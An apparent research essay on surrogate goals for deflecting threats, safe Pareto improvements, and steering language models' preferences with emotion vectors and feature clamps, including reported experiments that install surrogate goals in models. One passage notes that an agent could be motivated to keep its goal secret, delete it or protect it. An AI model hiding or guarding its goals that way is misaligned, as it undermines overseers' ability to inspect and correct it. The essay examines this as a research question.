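The effect of emotion vectors on choices may not carry over to every model. In Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026), the vectors predicted preferences about as well in Llama 3.1 8B as in Claude, but steering shifted the average score by less than five points in the two cases described in detail. Only 3 of 35 emotions shifted it in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training, which seemed to make positive emotions count against harmful activities. The choice of layer may also be a reason, since Hong steered at a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model, while Sofroniew and colleagues found strong effects only when they steered Claude's middle layers.

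In all the successful experiments, the researchers steered the two options differently, which the bridge clamp did not do. If a push adds the same amount to both options, it cancels out of the comparison. The clamp goes further by holding the bridge feature at one value everywhere, so descriptions of a trip to the bridge and a trip to a museum have exactly the same bridge strength at the clamped layer. Other features still distinguish the two, so the model could still prefer one of them. But the clamp made the bridge more prominent while removing one of the differences that a preference for the bridge could have been based on.

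### What a surrogate goal is for

A surrogate goal, by contrast, should strongly affect a few choices and otherwise go unnoticed. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) introduces the idea with a story about Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob can exploit this by threatening to kill her unless she pays. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If all goes well, Bob will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a harmless metal ball.

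In Baumann's notation, Alice's original utility function *U* becomes *U*′ = *U* + *V*, where *V* stands for the surrogate goal. (In the notation used above, this would be *V* + λ*S*, with *S* falling when someone makes the sphere.) Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change their values like this and is mainly thinking of AI systems. In a footnote, Baumann suggests a possible human example but calls it debatable: strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might act as a surrogate for concern about a country or religion. If so, the example is encouraging, because people can be outraged by a burning flag without thinking about flags on most days.

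The surrogate has to matter about as much as the original goal when someone makes a threat. Suppose Alice values her life at 100 and gives in whenever the threatened loss is larger than the demand. Bob demands something worth 60 to her. If she values the sphere at only 50, she refuses, and Bob has a reason to threaten her life again. If she values it at 500, Bob can demand nearly 500 instead of nearly 100, so he has more to gain from extortion. If she values it at 100, she responds to both threats in the same way.

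Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it leaves threats as attractive to threateners as before. A goal that made threats less attractive could give threateners a reason to punish Alice for adopting it, and they would direct the punishment at what she originally cared about. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if Alice cares equally about both goals, Bob is indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the harmful one. They suggest that an agent could also give in slightly less often to threats against the original goal, but it might then respond badly to a threatener who ignores the surrogate.

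The same logic applies to conflicts in which both sides might make demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two invented countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil reserves. Each can send its army to claim the desert or hold back, and if both send armies, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments don't know the best strategy or how likely war is, so they leave the decision to expert representatives.

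The parliaments can still improve on this by changing the instructions together. They forbid the representatives to use armies, so each country can only send its leader to claim the desert or hold back. They also tell the representatives to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one. For the representatives, the new game has the same structure as the old one, so they should play it the same way. Where they would have gone to war, two unarmed leaders now make rival claims. In all other cases, neither country does worse than before.

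A change of instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every side at least as well off as the default. The advantage is that nobody has to estimate the probability of war. But the argument depends on the representatives being as concerned about a clash of leaders as they are about war. If they thought the clash was less bad, they might claim the desert more often, and one country could lose a desert it would otherwise have kept.

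### How much a surrogate goal would interfere

Baumann requires a surrogate goal not to interfere with other goals when nobody is making a threat. The formula shows how hard this is in a particular case. Let *L* be the loss that the original threat would cause, and let *T* be the amount by which carrying out the surrogate threat would lower *S*. Equal concern means that λ*T* = *L*, so λ = *L*/*T*. An ordinary action that changes *S* by *s* then counts for

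λ*s* = *L* × (*s*/*T*).

Interference therefore depends on how the effects of ordinary actions compare with the effect of the threat. Suppose Alice would pay $5 million to stay alive, and a platinum sphere matters as much to her as death. If an ordinary action raises the probability of a sphere by one in a billion, it counts as a loss of half a cent, so she can go about her life as before.

Burning money, the surrogate threat in the experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, is a more awkward target because money sometimes burns by accident. If a rival can do $500 of damage to a business by spending $100 on negative ads, burning $100 must count as a loss of $500. The agent would then spend up to $50 to save a $10 bill from a fire. If $100 could pay for a killing, again valued at $5 million, the agent would spend up to $500,000 to save the same bill. A surrogate goal that matches extreme threats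 could badly distort ordinary decisions, even in an agent that never mentions money.

A rare surrogate avoids this problem but can be harder to match to the original threat. A platinum sphere of the size Baumann describes would weigh almost 900 kg and cost far more than many ways of harming someone, so Bob may prefer the original threat. Burning $100 costs a threatener exactly as much as spending $100 on ads, but the comparison is often less clear. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that usually neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the threatener.

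Baumann's more elegant solution is a dormant goal that activates only when someone makes a threat. Alice would then be indifferent to platinum spheres that came about in any other way, and *s* would be zero for an accidental fire. This requires a reliable way to recognize threats, which Baumann expects to be quite difficult to distinguish from offers of mutually beneficial trade.

A strong surrogate goal could also give an agent reasons to interfere with the goal. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has an incentive to keep this secret, because threats against it can now hurt her. She may also want to delete the goal, or to protect it with another surrogate, an objection that Baumann credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. One possible remedy is to make the agent value keeping its new goals. These incentives would affect only a few decisions, but those could be important.

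### Whether strength brings intrusion in practice

Neither Anthropic nor the proponents of surrogate goals seem to have connected Golden Gate Claude with the proposal, so any lesson has to come from comparing how the two work. An agent that mentioned platinum spheres as often as Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge would be bad at negotiating and even worse as an assistant. Threateners need to know about the surrogate goal, but a developer can announce it without making the agent keep bringing it up.

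Golden Gate Claude is weak evidence that a strong goal would have to intrude, because the clamp and a surrogate goal are strong in different ways. The clamp made the bridge salient at every token, whether or not it was relevant, and gave the model no evident reason to choose one outcome over another. A surrogate goal needs weight in choices about threats, and in principle that weight can be very large without affecting an unrelated task such as writing a pretzel recipe.

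The usual ways of installing a goal may still make it come up more often as well as affect decisions more. Emotion vectors show how this could happen. Sofroniew and colleagues changed a model's preferences by applying these vectors to descriptions of activities, but applying the same vectors more broadly also made the model's text more emotional. If training taught a model to dread burning money by making a similar direction active on most inputs, the dread would probably show in unrelated answers. Whether training can avoid this depends on the examples, and contrastive ones seem to help.

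In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiments on surrogate goals that they knew of. The methods that made models take surrogate threats most seriously did not have the largest side effects, so giving a goal more weight does not always make it more intrusive. A simple prompt was by far the worst at making models respond to surrogate threats as they do to ordinary ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, it also changed behavior by more than 10 percentage points in scenarios where money burned without any threat, which the researchers consider unacceptable in most circumstances. Fine-tuning produced the closest match to ordinary threats. The three-step method, which detects a surrogate threat and translates it into an ordinary one before responding, was a close second and had the smallest side effects.

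The three-step method is close to Baumann's dormant goal. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original question and answers as it would have without the goal, so interference can come only from mistakes in detection. If it finds one, the whole system treats burning money about as seriously as real harm, although the step that makes the decision contains no reference to burning money. The first step checks every input for surrogate threats, which is a form of constant attention, but it happens in a separate context and needn't affect the answer.

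One could object that such a system doesn't really care about burning money. An attention-based theory of desire gives little reason to say that it does, while an action-based theory gives more. To deflect threats, it may be enough that the system reliably responds as if it cared and that threateners can verify this.

These experiments are only a modest test of the worry, because the researchers didn't count how often a model brought up burning money in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on how often the models agreed with 197 statements about opinions and character, but a model that only agrees or disagrees has little opportunity to bring up an unrelated topic.
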